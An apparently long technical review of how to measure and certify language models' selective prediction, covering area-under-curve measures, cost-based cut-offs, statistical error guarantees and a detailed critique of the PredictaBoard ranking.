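The headline figure overstates the disagreement between the two measures. In the table of ranks on the original, unresampled test sets, the same methods take the top three places under both measures on three of the six datasets. The remaining changes are real, but some of the five reversals probably involve nearly tied scores.

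### Should confident failures count for more?

The objection to AURC depends on AUROC being the right measure of a good ordering. AUROC penalizes each misplaced failure in proportion to the number of successes ranked below it, but a user with a strict error limit doesn't weigh failures that way. At a tolerance of 5%, Pair 3 is useless and Pair 4 answers 55% of the questions, so this user would choose Pair 4, which also has the better AURC. At 10% the user would choose Pair 3, so neither area gives the right choice at both tolerances.

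When the pairs share one model, AUGRC adds no information to AUROC, because with A fixed it is a linear function of AUROC and ranks the pairs in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies when to trust automated diagnoses of rare diseases, therefore doesn't count AUGRC as independent support for its AUROC results. It also reports that the area under the whole curve can disagree with a single operating point. On a task of linking names in text to database entries, one confidence score had the better AUGRC (0.102 against 0.113), but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the paper's 10% operating point, though the test was too small to settle that gap.

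### Estimating the areas

An area under the curve computed on a small test set is only an estimate. Zhou and colleagues split test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared each batch's AURC with the AURC of the whole set. The usual formula is slightly biased but converges on the right value as the batch size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* had introduced a simpler score, SELE, as a lower bound. SELE stayed well below the whole-set value, and doubling it tended to give a value that was too high.

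The multipliers are largest and most uncertain at the top of the ranking. For a test of 1,000 questions, Zhou and colleagues' approximation gives the multiplier a standard error of about 0.03 for a question in the middle of the ranking and about 0.3 for a question in the top 1%.

Differences in how people compute the area matter too:

- **The range of coverages.** *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tried to reproduce an earlier result whose AURC came without a stated range, so it had to compute the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For one model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the earlier claim held only on the shorter range.
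- **Merging portions of the test.** The Pap smear study got an AURC of 0.0045 for its single classifier by averaging five test portions and 0.0072 by pooling them.
- **Straight lines between points.** Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, shows that drawing them makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose one cut-off accepts three questions out of ten with no failures, and the next accepts nine with three failures. A user who accepts three of the six extra questions at random expects 1.5 failures in six, or 25%. The straight line gives 17%.

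The last problem arises when many questions share the same score. It doesn't affect generalised risk, where a straight line between two cut-offs gives the correct expected value.

### Putting a price on errors and rejections

Many users can't name a maximum error rate but can estimate what a mistake costs them compared with sending the question to a person. Let a rejection cost 1, an error cost k and a right answer cost nothing. If the model's chance of success on a question is p, accepting it costs k(1 − p) on average and rejecting it costs 1. The user should therefore accept when:

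1 − p < 1/k

This is Chow's rule, which goes back to his work on character recognition. With k = 5, the user accepts questions with a failure chance below 20%. The average cost per question is then:

cost = (1 − coverage) + k × (share of all questions accepted and answered wrongly)

The bell-curve example compared a model with 80% accuracy and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.70 against a model with 65% accuracy and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.90. If both predictors are calibrated, the rule gives these results:

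| Cost of an error (k) | Accept when p is above | Stronger model: coverage | Stronger model: cost | Weaker model: coverage | Weaker model: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 87% | 0.56 | 58% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 59% | 0.77 | 48% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.94 | 35% | 0.79 |

At k = 5, for example, a user of the stronger model rejects 41.3% of the questions and accepts wrong answers on another 7.1%, so the cost is 0.413 + 5 × 0.071 = 0.77. The stronger model has the lower cost until an error costs about 3.4 times as much as a rejection, and beyond that the weaker model does. At k = 10, using the stronger model costs only 6% less than sending every question to a person, which costs 1 per question.

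A cost and a tolerance lead to different cut-offs even when they look equivalent. With a cost of k = 10, the user rejects any question with a failure chance above 10%. A tolerance of 10% limits only the average failure rate among accepted questions, so the user can keep adding doubtful questions as long as easy ones keep that average within 10%. With the weaker model at that tolerance, the last questions accepted have a 32% chance of failure. If an error costs 10, each of these questions costs 3.2 on average when accepted and 1 when rejected. A user who can state k would do better to use it directly.

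Chow's rule also needs calibrated probabilities, because it compares p with a fixed number. In the ten-question example with k = 3, the rule sets the cut-off at 0.67, so the user rejects a question with p = 0.65 that Pair 1's model gets right. The cost is 0.6 per question, compared with 0.5 for the best cut-off in hindsight. A tester who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead choose the cut-off with the lowest cost on validation questions.

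The last term in the cost formula is k times the generalised risk, so if a user picked the coverage at random between 0 and 1, the expected cost would be ½ + k · AUGRC. At k = 10 that is 1.18 for the stronger model and 1.34 for the weaker one, both worse than rejecting everything. AUGRC therefore ranks the pairs by their expected cost for a user who picks the coverage at random. If the user chooses a sensible cut-off instead, the cost is 0.94 for the stronger model and 0.79 for the weaker one, so the order reverses.

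When nobody knows k, the tester can plot the cost over a range of k values. Hanczar's "cost-reject space" does this by drawing each classifier as a line that shows its normalised cost at each normalised rejection cost. A reader with a value of k in mind can then look up which classifier is better at that value.

### Errors that don't all cost the same

Usable coverage, the areas and the simple form of Chow's rule all count every mistake as equally bad, which can mislead. In the Pap smear study, the combined classifier halved the single classifier's AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and made fewer errors, 25 against 31. But it missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single classifier missed 10. The single classifier's extra errors were false alarms, 21 against 11. If neither rejects anything, the single classifier does less harm whenever a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false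 alarm, as it surely is in cancer screening.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own cost. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. By the same reasoning as before, the model should answer when:

p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L)

For a question with L = 5, the model should answer if its chance of success is at least 50%. With L = 20, it needs at least 86%, and with L of 2 or less it should always answer. To set L, language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. This gives a consistent scale, but the costs are still language models' judgements, and Lei and colleagues checked them against people only on selected questions.

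Each system's score is the area under its utility curve, rescaled so that 0 is the worst that any system could do on the same questions and 1 the best. Among 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the largest share of the answerable questions correctly, 75%, and scored 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly but had the highest score, 0.823, mainly because half of the 15,000 questions have no proper answer. Gemini declined 92% of those, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. The result is evidence that cautious models do well when errors carry a high penalty, but it doesn't test how well a success predictor ranks the questions, because the confidence score was only whether the model answered or refused.

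Their score is also an area, so it averages over coverages that no single user would choose. Someone who knows the cost of each kind of error can instead add up the costs at the chosen cut-off.

### One comparison under every measure

The table scores the two bell-curve pairs with each of the measures that don't need a cost.

| Measure | Stronger model | Weaker model | Better pair |
|---|---|---|---|
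| Usable coverage at 5% tolerance | 8% | 41% | Weaker |
| Usable coverage at 20% tolerance | 100% | 77% | Stronger |
| AURC | 0.111 | 0.111 | Tie |
| E-AURC | 0.090 | 0.041 | Weaker |
| NAURC | 0.50 | 0.15 | Weaker |
| AUGRC | 0.068 | 0.084 | Stronger |

The two pairs tie on AURC because the weaker model's advantage at low coverage cancels its disadvantage at high coverage. AUGRC gives more weight to accuracy. The weaker model's errors alone add 0.061 to its AUGRC, so its predictor would need an AUROC of 0.97 to match the stronger pair. At an error tolerance of 5%, an AUROC of 0.78 is enough to match it.

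The choice of measure should depend on what the user knows. Someone with a fixed error limit needs the usable coverage at that limit. Someone who can put a cost on mistakes needs the expected cost, calculated at several values of k if the cost of a mistake is uncertain. An area under the curve makes sense when a benchmark serves users with many different needs, or when a developer wants a stable number to improve. If all plausible users fall within a certain range, the area should cover only that range, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this.

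Some recent papers report both an area and results at fixed points on the curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, gives AURC relative to a random ordering and the coverage at several target error rates. *ShiftGuard* gives AURC and the selective error at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. If different pairs do better at different fixed points, their curves cross, and readers can use the row for their own limit and ignore the area.

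## Setting the cut-off and checking that the error rate holds on new questions

A user has to set the cut-off before new questions arrive, and a cut-off that kept the error rate within the tolerance on the test questions may not do so on the new ones.

### Why the test set flatters the pair

The error rate observed at any cut-off can differ from the true rate by chance. With 200 accepted questions and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 3.5% or 6.5% would be common. A tester who picks the loosest cut-off that passes tends to pick one where chance made the observed rate lower than the true rate.

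Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives a rough argument for how often a cut-off that passes on the observed error rate has a true error rate above the tolerance. If the true error rate rises smoothly with coverage, the loosest passing cut-off sits close to the point where the true rate equals the tolerance, and its true rate is too high about half the time. Brom then tested two models, Jev and Laya, which choose among options that a program supplies and return a probability for each. The test consisted of 190 evaluations, each of which repeated the choice of cut-off on thousands of random samples. In 147 of the evaluations, cut-offs chosen on the observed rate alone failed to keep the promised accuracy.

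In Luo and colleagues' medical test, the RLCR model met its 75% accuracy target on the validation questions but missed it on the test questions. On validation, 17 of its 21 answers were right, and a model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% would do at least that well 37% of the time.

### Choose the cut-off, freeze it, then test it

The repair is to choose the cut-off on one set of questions and report the result on another:

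1. Set aside calibration questions that played no part in training the predictor or choosing its settings. Half of the validation set will do if the other half chose the settings.
2. Before looking at the results, write down the tolerance, the confidence required and the rule for choosing the cut-off.
3. Apply the rule to the calibration questions. If no cut-off passes, the user rejects everything and coverage is 0.
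4. Freeze the cut-off as a value of p, such as 0.83.
5. Apply it to fresh questions from the same source. Report the coverage, the number of accepted questions, the errors among them and an upper limit on the error rate.
6. If the result is disappointing, report it anyway. A tester who moves the cut-off at this point needs another fresh set of questions.

A tester can prove the error limit statistically in either step 3 or step 5. A tester who proves it on the calibration questions can use the fresh ones just to report the observed error rate, but one who chose the cut-off by eye has to prove the limit on the fresh questions.

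### How many accepted questions it takes

To show that an error rate is below a limit, the tester calculates how likely the result would be if the true rate were equal to the limit. Suppose the user accepts 59 questions and the model gets all of them right. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%, so the tester can claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 questions the probability is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. For a limit of 1%, the tester needs 299 accepted questions with no errors.

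Errors are allowed if the user accepts more questions:

| Errors among accepted questions | Accepted questions needed to show an error rate below 5% | Accepted questions needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

With 1,000 accepted questions, the tester can claim an error rate below 5% only if the model makes at most 38 errors. That is an observed rate of 3.8%, so even a test of this size needs a margin of more than one percentage point.

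A good pair can easily fail a small test. If a pair's true error rate is 3%, its chance of passing is 17% with 59 accepted questions, where no errors are allowed, 40% with 208, and 94% with 1,000.

For any other result, the tester can compute the upper limit directly. With F errors among a accepted questions, the limit is the error rate b that solves the following equation, where C(a, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from a, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong (0.05 for 95% confidence):

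Σ C(a, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(a − j) = δ, for j from 0 to F

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which a spreadsheet calculates as BETA.INV(1 − δ, F + 1, a − F). Some methods instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but much looser at low error rates. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers both versions. With no errors and a 5% limit, Hoeffding's inequality needs 600 accepted questions, about ten times as many as the exact calculation.

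When a pair accepts only a small share of questions, its usable coverage is unconfirmed until someone runs a large test. In the ten-question example, Pair 2's usable coverage of 50% is based on five right answers, which can't rule out a true error rate of 45%. Ten right answers from a 500-question test give a coverage of 2% and can't rule out an error rate of 26%. At that coverage, the tester needs about 2,950 fresh questions to get 59 accepted ones, and about 14,950 to show an error rate below 1%.

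### A guaranteed selective error

The Clopper–Pearson limit holds for one cut-off chosen beforehand. If the tester searches many cut-offs for one with a low enough limit, each cut-off whose true error rate is too high could pass by chance. With 20 independent cut-offs whose error rates were all just above the tolerance, a test at 95% confidence would pass at least one of them 64% of the time. Real cut-offs accept many of the same questions, so the probability is lower, but the tester still has to correct for the search.

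Geifman and El-Yaniv pay for it by making every test stricter. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a set of m calibration questions, an error tolerance e and an accepted chance of failure δ:

1. Sort the calibration questions by predicted probability.
2. Put the cut-off in the middle of the list and count the accepted questions and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limit, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
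4. If the limit is below e, move the cut-off towards higher coverage. Otherwise, move it towards lower coverage.
5. After k rounds of halving the list, return the last cut-off and its limit.

With 5,000 questions, k is 13. The procedure assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, and that the model and its confidence score were fixed beforehand. The score can be poor, but the procedure then returns a limit far above e. The guarantee applies to the returned limit, so the user has to check that that limit is within the tolerance.

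Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on three sets of images at a confidence of 99.9%. They chose the cut-offs on half of the validation images (the calibration images) and measured the error on the other half (the test images). All 38 test error rates they report were within their targets, although many come from the same images, so they aren't 38 separate confirmations. On CIFAR-100 with a 2% target, the error was 1.19% on the calibration images and 1.87% on the test images. A cut-off that allowed 2% error on the calibration images would probably have given more than 2% on the test images.

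The published limits look too tight for 99.9% confidence. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the paper's coverage and error rate imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images. The formula then gives a limit of 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%, which corresponds to a failure chance of about 12%. Coverage at a real 99.9% confidence would be lower than the 78% in the paper. The proof also treats each cut-off as fixed in advance, although each new cut-off depends on the results of earlier steps.

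### Testing cut-offs from the strictest to the loosest

Writing down a list of cut-offs before seeing any results avoids that second problem. *I-CALM* (2026) does this with a grid of M cut-offs, computing the Clopper–Pearson limit for each at δ/M. It takes the loosest cut-off that passes and rejects every answer if none does. Testing more cut-offs means each one needs more accepted questions to pass. With 20 cut-offs and a 5% tolerance, a cut-off with no errors needs 117 accepted questions, compared with 59 for a single cut-off.

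Learn then Test, a risk-control method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2025, can use the full δ at every cut-off. The version that Brom tested starts with the strictest cut-off, moves to looser ones in order, and stops at the first that fails. It can select a cut-off whose true error rate is above the tolerance only if the first such cut-off passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. *CascadeFilter* (2026) uses the same argument to search a grid of threshold pairs, so making the grid finer in one direction doesn't lower its confidence level.

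An invented calibration set of 1,000 questions shows the difference between the rules. The tolerance is 5% and the confidence 95%.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Most errors allowed at full δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 0.80 | 520 | 16 | 3.1% | 17 |
| 0.75 | 650 | 28 | 4.3% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 750 | 37 | 4.9% | 27 |

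A user who looked only at the observed error would set the cut-off at 0.70 and get 75% coverage. Learn then Test accepts the first four cut-offs and rejects 0.75, so it chooses 0.80, with 52% coverage. The grid rule tests each cut-off at δ/6, which allows only 14 errors at 0.80. The observed errors exceed that limit, so the rule chooses 0.85, with 40% coverage.

The strictest cut-off on the list shouldn't accept too few questions. If it accepts only 59, one confident mistake ends the procedure with a coverage of 0. Starting at 150 or 200 accepted questions allows for a mistake or two.

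Learn then Test assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions come from the same source. It doesn't need the error rate to rise steadily with coverage, and a bump in the curve can only make it stop early. *COIN* (2025) does need a steady rise, because it takes the loosest cut-off whose limit on the error rate is within the tolerance, without dividing δ among the cut-offs. If the true error rate goes up and down, COIN can exceed the tolerance more often than δ allows.

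### How often the targets held

Learn then Test's guarantee held in all 190 of Brom's evaluations. Another rule uses a Bayesian lower limit to test every cut-off and keeps the loosest one that passes. It has no such guarantee, but on average it accepted more questions than Learn then Test in 128 of the evaluations and fewer in none.

Both rules did worse on questions from other sources. On about 6,000 new items, they stayed within the promised error rate in four of six cases. When Brom calibrated Jev on English and applied the cut-off to 51 other language settings, accuracy reached the promised 95% in only 8. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to push the error rate above a limit calibrated on clean text. A small calibration sample from the same source as the user's questions is therefore more useful than a large one from a different source.

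Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, counted successes over 1,000 random splits of the data. In their experiments, a language model reads two responses and picks the better one, which counts as right if a human annotator chose the same one. The confidence score comes after the model has seen the answers, and people's preferences are harder to predict than whether a mathematics answer is correct. The figures are weak evidence of how often a success predictor would meet its target, but the heuristic cut-off makes the same mistake in both cases.

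That heuristic takes the probabilities at face value, so for a target of 85% agreement it accepts every judgement with a confidence of at least 0.85. On two of the four datasets, AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF, it met the target in none of the 1,000 splits. Jin and colleagues compared it with methods that use 500 calibration examples to test cut-offs from the strictest down, at a 90% confidence level. Their own version, which uses a confidence score trained to rank agreements above disagreements, had the highest success rate in all eight settings, but that rate reached 90% in only two. On HH-RLHF it met the target in 51.6% of splits in one setting and 42.8% in the other.

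They attribute the shortfall to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. This can't be the whole reason, because testing from the strictest cut-off down doesn't require a steady rise. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing the target with the observed agreement on a finite test set, which counts some cut-offs as failures even though their true agreement is above 85%. The calibration also may not fully account for their cascade of three judges, in which later judges see only the cases that earlier ones rejected.

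Other trials report average errors, which are easier to keep within a target. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a language model judges whether factual answers are correct, and the average error over 100 random splits was at or below the target in every setting. The error typically varied by 1 to 2 points between splits. If the average were 19% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the splits would exceed a 20% tolerance. The paper's proof covers a fixed pair of thresholds, while its main experiments search many pairs without a correction, though it also reports a corrected version.

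Lin and Dong's method targets the average error rate. At a tolerance of 15%, it had average errors of 14.3% and 13.8% on two question-answering datasets, and it accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality. Its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies finite samples, where the guarantee depends on how often the running error rate crosses a thin band around the tolerance. A method that limits the chance of a bad cut-off is better for a user who will set the cut-off once and rely on it for a year.

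### Comparing two pairs on the same questions

Suppose Pair 5 accepts 42% of 1,000 fresh questions at its frozen cut-off, and Pair 6 accepts 46% at its own. Both accept 380 of the same questions, 40 go only to Pair 5 and 80 only to Pair 6. With u and v for those last two counts and n for the number of questions:

difference in coverage = (v − u)/n

standard error = √(u + v − (v − u)²/n) / n

The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 6.1 points. If the tester treated the results as two separate tests, the interval would run from −0.3 to 8.3, and the tester couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the lead. Questions that both pairs accept can't affect the difference, and pairing the results keeps them from adding to the uncertainty.

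A paired bootstrap gives nearly the same interval and also works for scores that have no simple formula:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the test with replacement, keeping both pairs' results for each question.
2. Compute the score for each pair and subtract.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

This treats the cut-offs as given. To include the chance variation from choosing them, the tester also redraws the calibration questions each time and chooses both cut-offs again. The tester can instead bootstrap the usable coverage read off the test curve, but that score can jump by tens of points when one answer changes, so the interval is only rough. Bootstrapping also doesn't remove the hindsight in the score.

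Coverage at a frozen cut-off is usable only if the pair's error rate is within the tolerance. A comparison of coverage should therefore include each pair's error limit, because otherwise a pair can rank higher by accepting too many wrong answers.

If the interval contains zero, the tester has failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the pairs are equal. Brom claims equivalence only when the 90% interval lies entirely within a margin fixed beforehand. For accuracy on 2,000 items, Brom uses a margin of 2 points, because a paired comparison of that size can't detect a smaller difference. A tester with 300 questions will need a wider margin.

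### Questions that come in groups

Results on questions about the same passage, or on repeated runs of the same question, tend to be similar, so they give less information than results on the same number of independent questions. If 1,000 questions come in groups of five and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured error rate is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the test gives about as much information as 333 independent questions. The 59-question rule also assumes independent questions, so 59 right answers about 12 passages don't show an error rate below 5%.

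*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four setups for AI code review, each tested on eight cases with three runs per case. Treating each setup's 24 runs as independent gave two differences with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. When Kwon compared whole cases instead, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109. The first difference came from a setup that did better on five cases, worse on none and equally well on the other three. Five wins out of five have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so more runs of the same eight cases would have lowered it only if they turned a tie into a win.

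In a bootstrap, the tester accounts for groups by resampling whole groups. With only a handful of groups, no method gives a trustworthy interval, so the tester needs more groups.

### Picking the best of many

The winning pair's score tends to be too high for the same reason as a score from a cut-off chosen on the test questions. If 20 pairs have the same true coverage and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the top pair will on average score 2.8 points above its true value. With 492 pairs, the number on PredictaBoard, the gap would be about 4.5 points. Pairs tested on the same questions share some of their measurement error, which reduces the effect.

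Correcting for this takes more data. To claim with 95% confidence that whichever of 492 pairs scores best has an error rate below 5%, the tester can test each pair's frozen cut-off at δ/492. A pair with no errors then needs 180 accepted questions instead of 59, only about three times as many. For differences between pairs, the tester can use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kwon had four comparisons, so the p-value of 0.0625 became 0.25.

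Choosing the best pair on the calibration questions and testing only that pair on fresh ones often requires fewer questions. Because the fresh test then involves a single pair and a single cut-off, 59 accepted questions without an error are again enough.

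## Ranking many pairs, as PredictaBoard does

*PredictaBoard* ranks 492 pairs of language model and success predictor. Anyone making such a ranking has to decide which models and predictors to combine, which tolerances to compare the pairs at, and whether to credit a good result to the model or the predictor. *PredictaBoard*'s published figures are detailed enough to work out how much each decision changes the order.

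### The models, questions and predictors

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on each question of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and engineering, with up to ten options each. Three of the models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other 38 are open models with up to 95 billion parameters, whose results come from a public leaderboard run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face. These 38 also have results on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

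Pacchiardi and colleagues split MMLU-Pro randomly into training, validation and test questions. They held out all of BIG-Bench Hard to test how well a predictor trained on one kind of question does on another.

Each predictor is a small classifier trained on one model's results. It receives the question as a list of numbers, which the researchers produced in four ways: with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, with Word2Vec (which assigns numbers to words), with FastText (which also uses parts of words), or by counting words. Three classifiers turn these numbers into a probability of success. Two are logistic regressions with different penalties against overfitting, labelled l1 and l2. The paper's table of settings lists an l2 penalty for the classifier labelled l1 and an l1 penalty for the one labelled l2, so the labels below may be swapped. The third classifier is XGBoost, which combines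 many small decision trees. With 41 models, four representations and three classifiers, there are 492 pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models as predictors, but these weren't competitive with the simpler ones.

### What the predictors achieved

On the MMLU-Pro test questions, most predictors performed close to chance, some slightly better and some slightly worse. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. No representation was best for every model. XGBoost had lower Winkler's scores than the logistic regressions, which suggests that XGBoost was poorly calibrated.

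Part of the reason is that many of the models are weak. The bottom two get about 11% of the questions right, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and nobody can tell from a question whether a guess will be right. For the low-accuracy models, no predictor had a Winkler's score above 0, and the OpenAI embeddings did much worse than word counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the richer representation in the embeddings led the classifiers to overfit. For the high-accuracy models, the OpenAI embeddings gave the best scores.

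The next table lists every pair that ranks in the top five at at least one of the three tolerances. All nine use the OpenAI embeddings. The accuracies are for all of MMLU-Pro, and the other columns are for the test questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Classifier | Usable coverage, 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75.6% | l2 | 80.8% | 22.2% | 0% | 0.850 |
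| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.6% | l2 | 84.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 0.850 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75.6% | l1 | 78.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 0.847 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.6% | l1 | 80.8% | 16.2% | 0% | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.6% | XGBoost | 74.7% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 0.836 |
| Tess-v2.5.2-Qwen2-72B | 55.9% | l2 | 24.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.5% | l1 | 23.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0.720 |
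| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75.6% | XGBoost | 78.8% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-70B-Synthia | 46.9% | l1 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.654 |

At a 20% tolerance, the GPT-4o pairs score well with little help from the predictor. GPT-4o is already right 75.6% of the time, so accuracy only has to rise by about 4 points. The best pair achieves this by rejecting 15% of the questions, about half of which GPT-4o would have answered correctly. The best usable coverage drops to 22% at a 10% tolerance and to 5% at a 5% tolerance. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that it is close to zero for every pair at still stricter tolerances.

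A predictor with an AUROC of about 0.7 leads to a drop of this size. For a model with 75.6% accuracy and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.70, the bell-curve calculation used earlier for the two invented pairs gives usable coverage of 84% at a 20% tolerance, 25% at 10% and 3.5% at 5%, close to the figures in the table. To cover half the questions at a 5% tolerance, the same model would need a predictor with an AUROC of about 0.87.

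Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the predictor in one GPT-4o pair. The questions it wrongly expected the model to fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The questions it was wrongly confident the model would get right were short and often looked straightforward. They attribute these errors to the base model, since the predictor's estimates weren't unreasonable. The predictor may instead have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, but can't tell which questions within a kind the model will fail. That would also explain why it does so badly at strict tolerances, where the user needs a group of questions that the model almost never fails.

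### How many questions the ranking rests on

The strictest column of the table depends on few answers. Every coverage in the paper's figures is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that the researchers read each curve at 100 evenly spaced points. If so, a pair that could cover half a percent of the questions would be listed with a coverage of 0.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't state the size of the test split. Their printed example questions are numbered up to 2,162, so if those numbers count test questions, the split has at least that many, or about a fifth of MMLU-Pro. With 2,200 test questions, 2% coverage is about 44 questions, but showing an error rate below 5% requires 59 accepted questions even with no errors. The leading coverage of 5.1% would be about 111 questions with up to five errors, and showing an error rate below 5% with five errors requires 208.

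The researchers also read these coverages off the test curve in hindsight and picked the top five from 492 pairs, and both steps inflate the winners' results. The order at a 5% tolerance is therefore mostly noise. The differences at 20% between GPT-4o and the open models are far too large for noise to explain.

### Whether less accurate models win

The least accurate model in the table's nine pairs, Llama-3-70B-Synthia, still ranks 11th of 41 for accuracy. PredictaBoard is therefore weak evidence that a less accurate model with predictable failures can give more usable coverage, although the paper's opening illustration shows such a case.

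Some results weakly support it. At a 5% tolerance, three of the top five pairs use models with accuracies of 47% to 56%, while no pair with GPT-4o mini, which is 65% accurate, has a coverage above 2%. With the l2 classifier, Tess-v2.5.2-Qwen2-72B has a coverage of 3% and both GPT-4o models have 0%. But the August GPT-4o with the l1 classifier beats all three open models in the table at every tolerance.

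The paper also plots two pairs whose order changes between the 20% and 10% tolerances. One combines GPT-4o with a predictor that counts words, and the other combines calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b, an open model with 58% accuracy, with a predictor that uses the OpenAI embeddings. At one of the two tolerances, the second pair gives more usable coverage, even though its model is 18 points less accurate. The reversal depends on GPT-4o having the worse predictor. When both models are paired with predictors that use the OpenAI embeddings and the same classifier, GPT-4o is ahead at both tolerances.

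The failures of the weaker models seem slightly easier to predict. Among the accurate models, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that AUROC tends to fall as accuracy rises. NAURC, the area measure that is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, is also better for the weaker models. Calculated from the table, it is about 0.56 for the best August GPT-4o pair, 0.51 for Tess, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 and 0.48 for Synthia. Each figure could be off by about 0.03, because the accuracies come from the whole dataset and the AUARCs from the test split. This advantage is too small to make up for the difference in accuracy. To stay within a 10% tolerance, GPT-4o's user has to accept successes at 2.9 times the rate of failures, and Tess's user at 7.1 times.

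### Unfamiliar questions

Predictors trained on MMLU-Pro did much worse on BIG-Bench Hard. Their AUROCs ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.6, and a value below 0.5 means that the predictor tends to rank failures above successes. These are some of the pairs that the paper lists as leaders:

| Model | Representation and classifier | Usable coverage, 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
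| calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b | FastText, l1 | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b | FastText, l2 | 48.5% | 4.0% | 0% |
| calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b | OpenAI, l1 | 37.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | FastText, l1 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Trinity-2-Codestral-22B | Word2Vec, l2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the leaders on BIG-Bench Hard differ from those on MMLU-Pro, and suggest that the MMLU-Pro leaders may not generalise best. The leading models changed partly because GPT-4o has no BIG-Bench Hard results, so it couldn't lead. The change of representation is more informative. OpenAI embeddings took all nine places on MMLU-Pro, but all five leaders on BIG-Bench Hard at a 10% tolerance use FastText or Word2Vec.

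No pair had any usable coverage at a 5% tolerance on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper's list of 14 leaders still includes five pairs for that tolerance, picked arbitrarily from pairs that all tied at zero. Two of those five have a usable coverage of 0 at all three tolerances. A ranking should leave places empty when every entry scores 0.

### PredictaBoard today

*PredictaBoard* appeared in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper mentions a forthcoming competition and a leaderboard that could follow. In September 2025, PredictaBoard's website had neither and still covered the same 41 models and two datasets.

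The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the coverage figures and the leaders' names don't help someone choosing a model now. The tolerances are also outdated, because only the 5% column would still distinguish between predictors for a model that gets 90% of MMLU-Pro right.

The steep fall in coverage when the tolerance drops from 20% to 10% should still hold, because it follows arithmetically for any model with about 75% accuracy and a predictor with an AUROC near 0.7. Predictors probably still do worse on unfamiliar questions, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found this in one of their probes. The low AUROCs are less likely to hold, because these predictors used simple classifiers and were given only the question text. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes, which used the model's activations, did much better on MATH.

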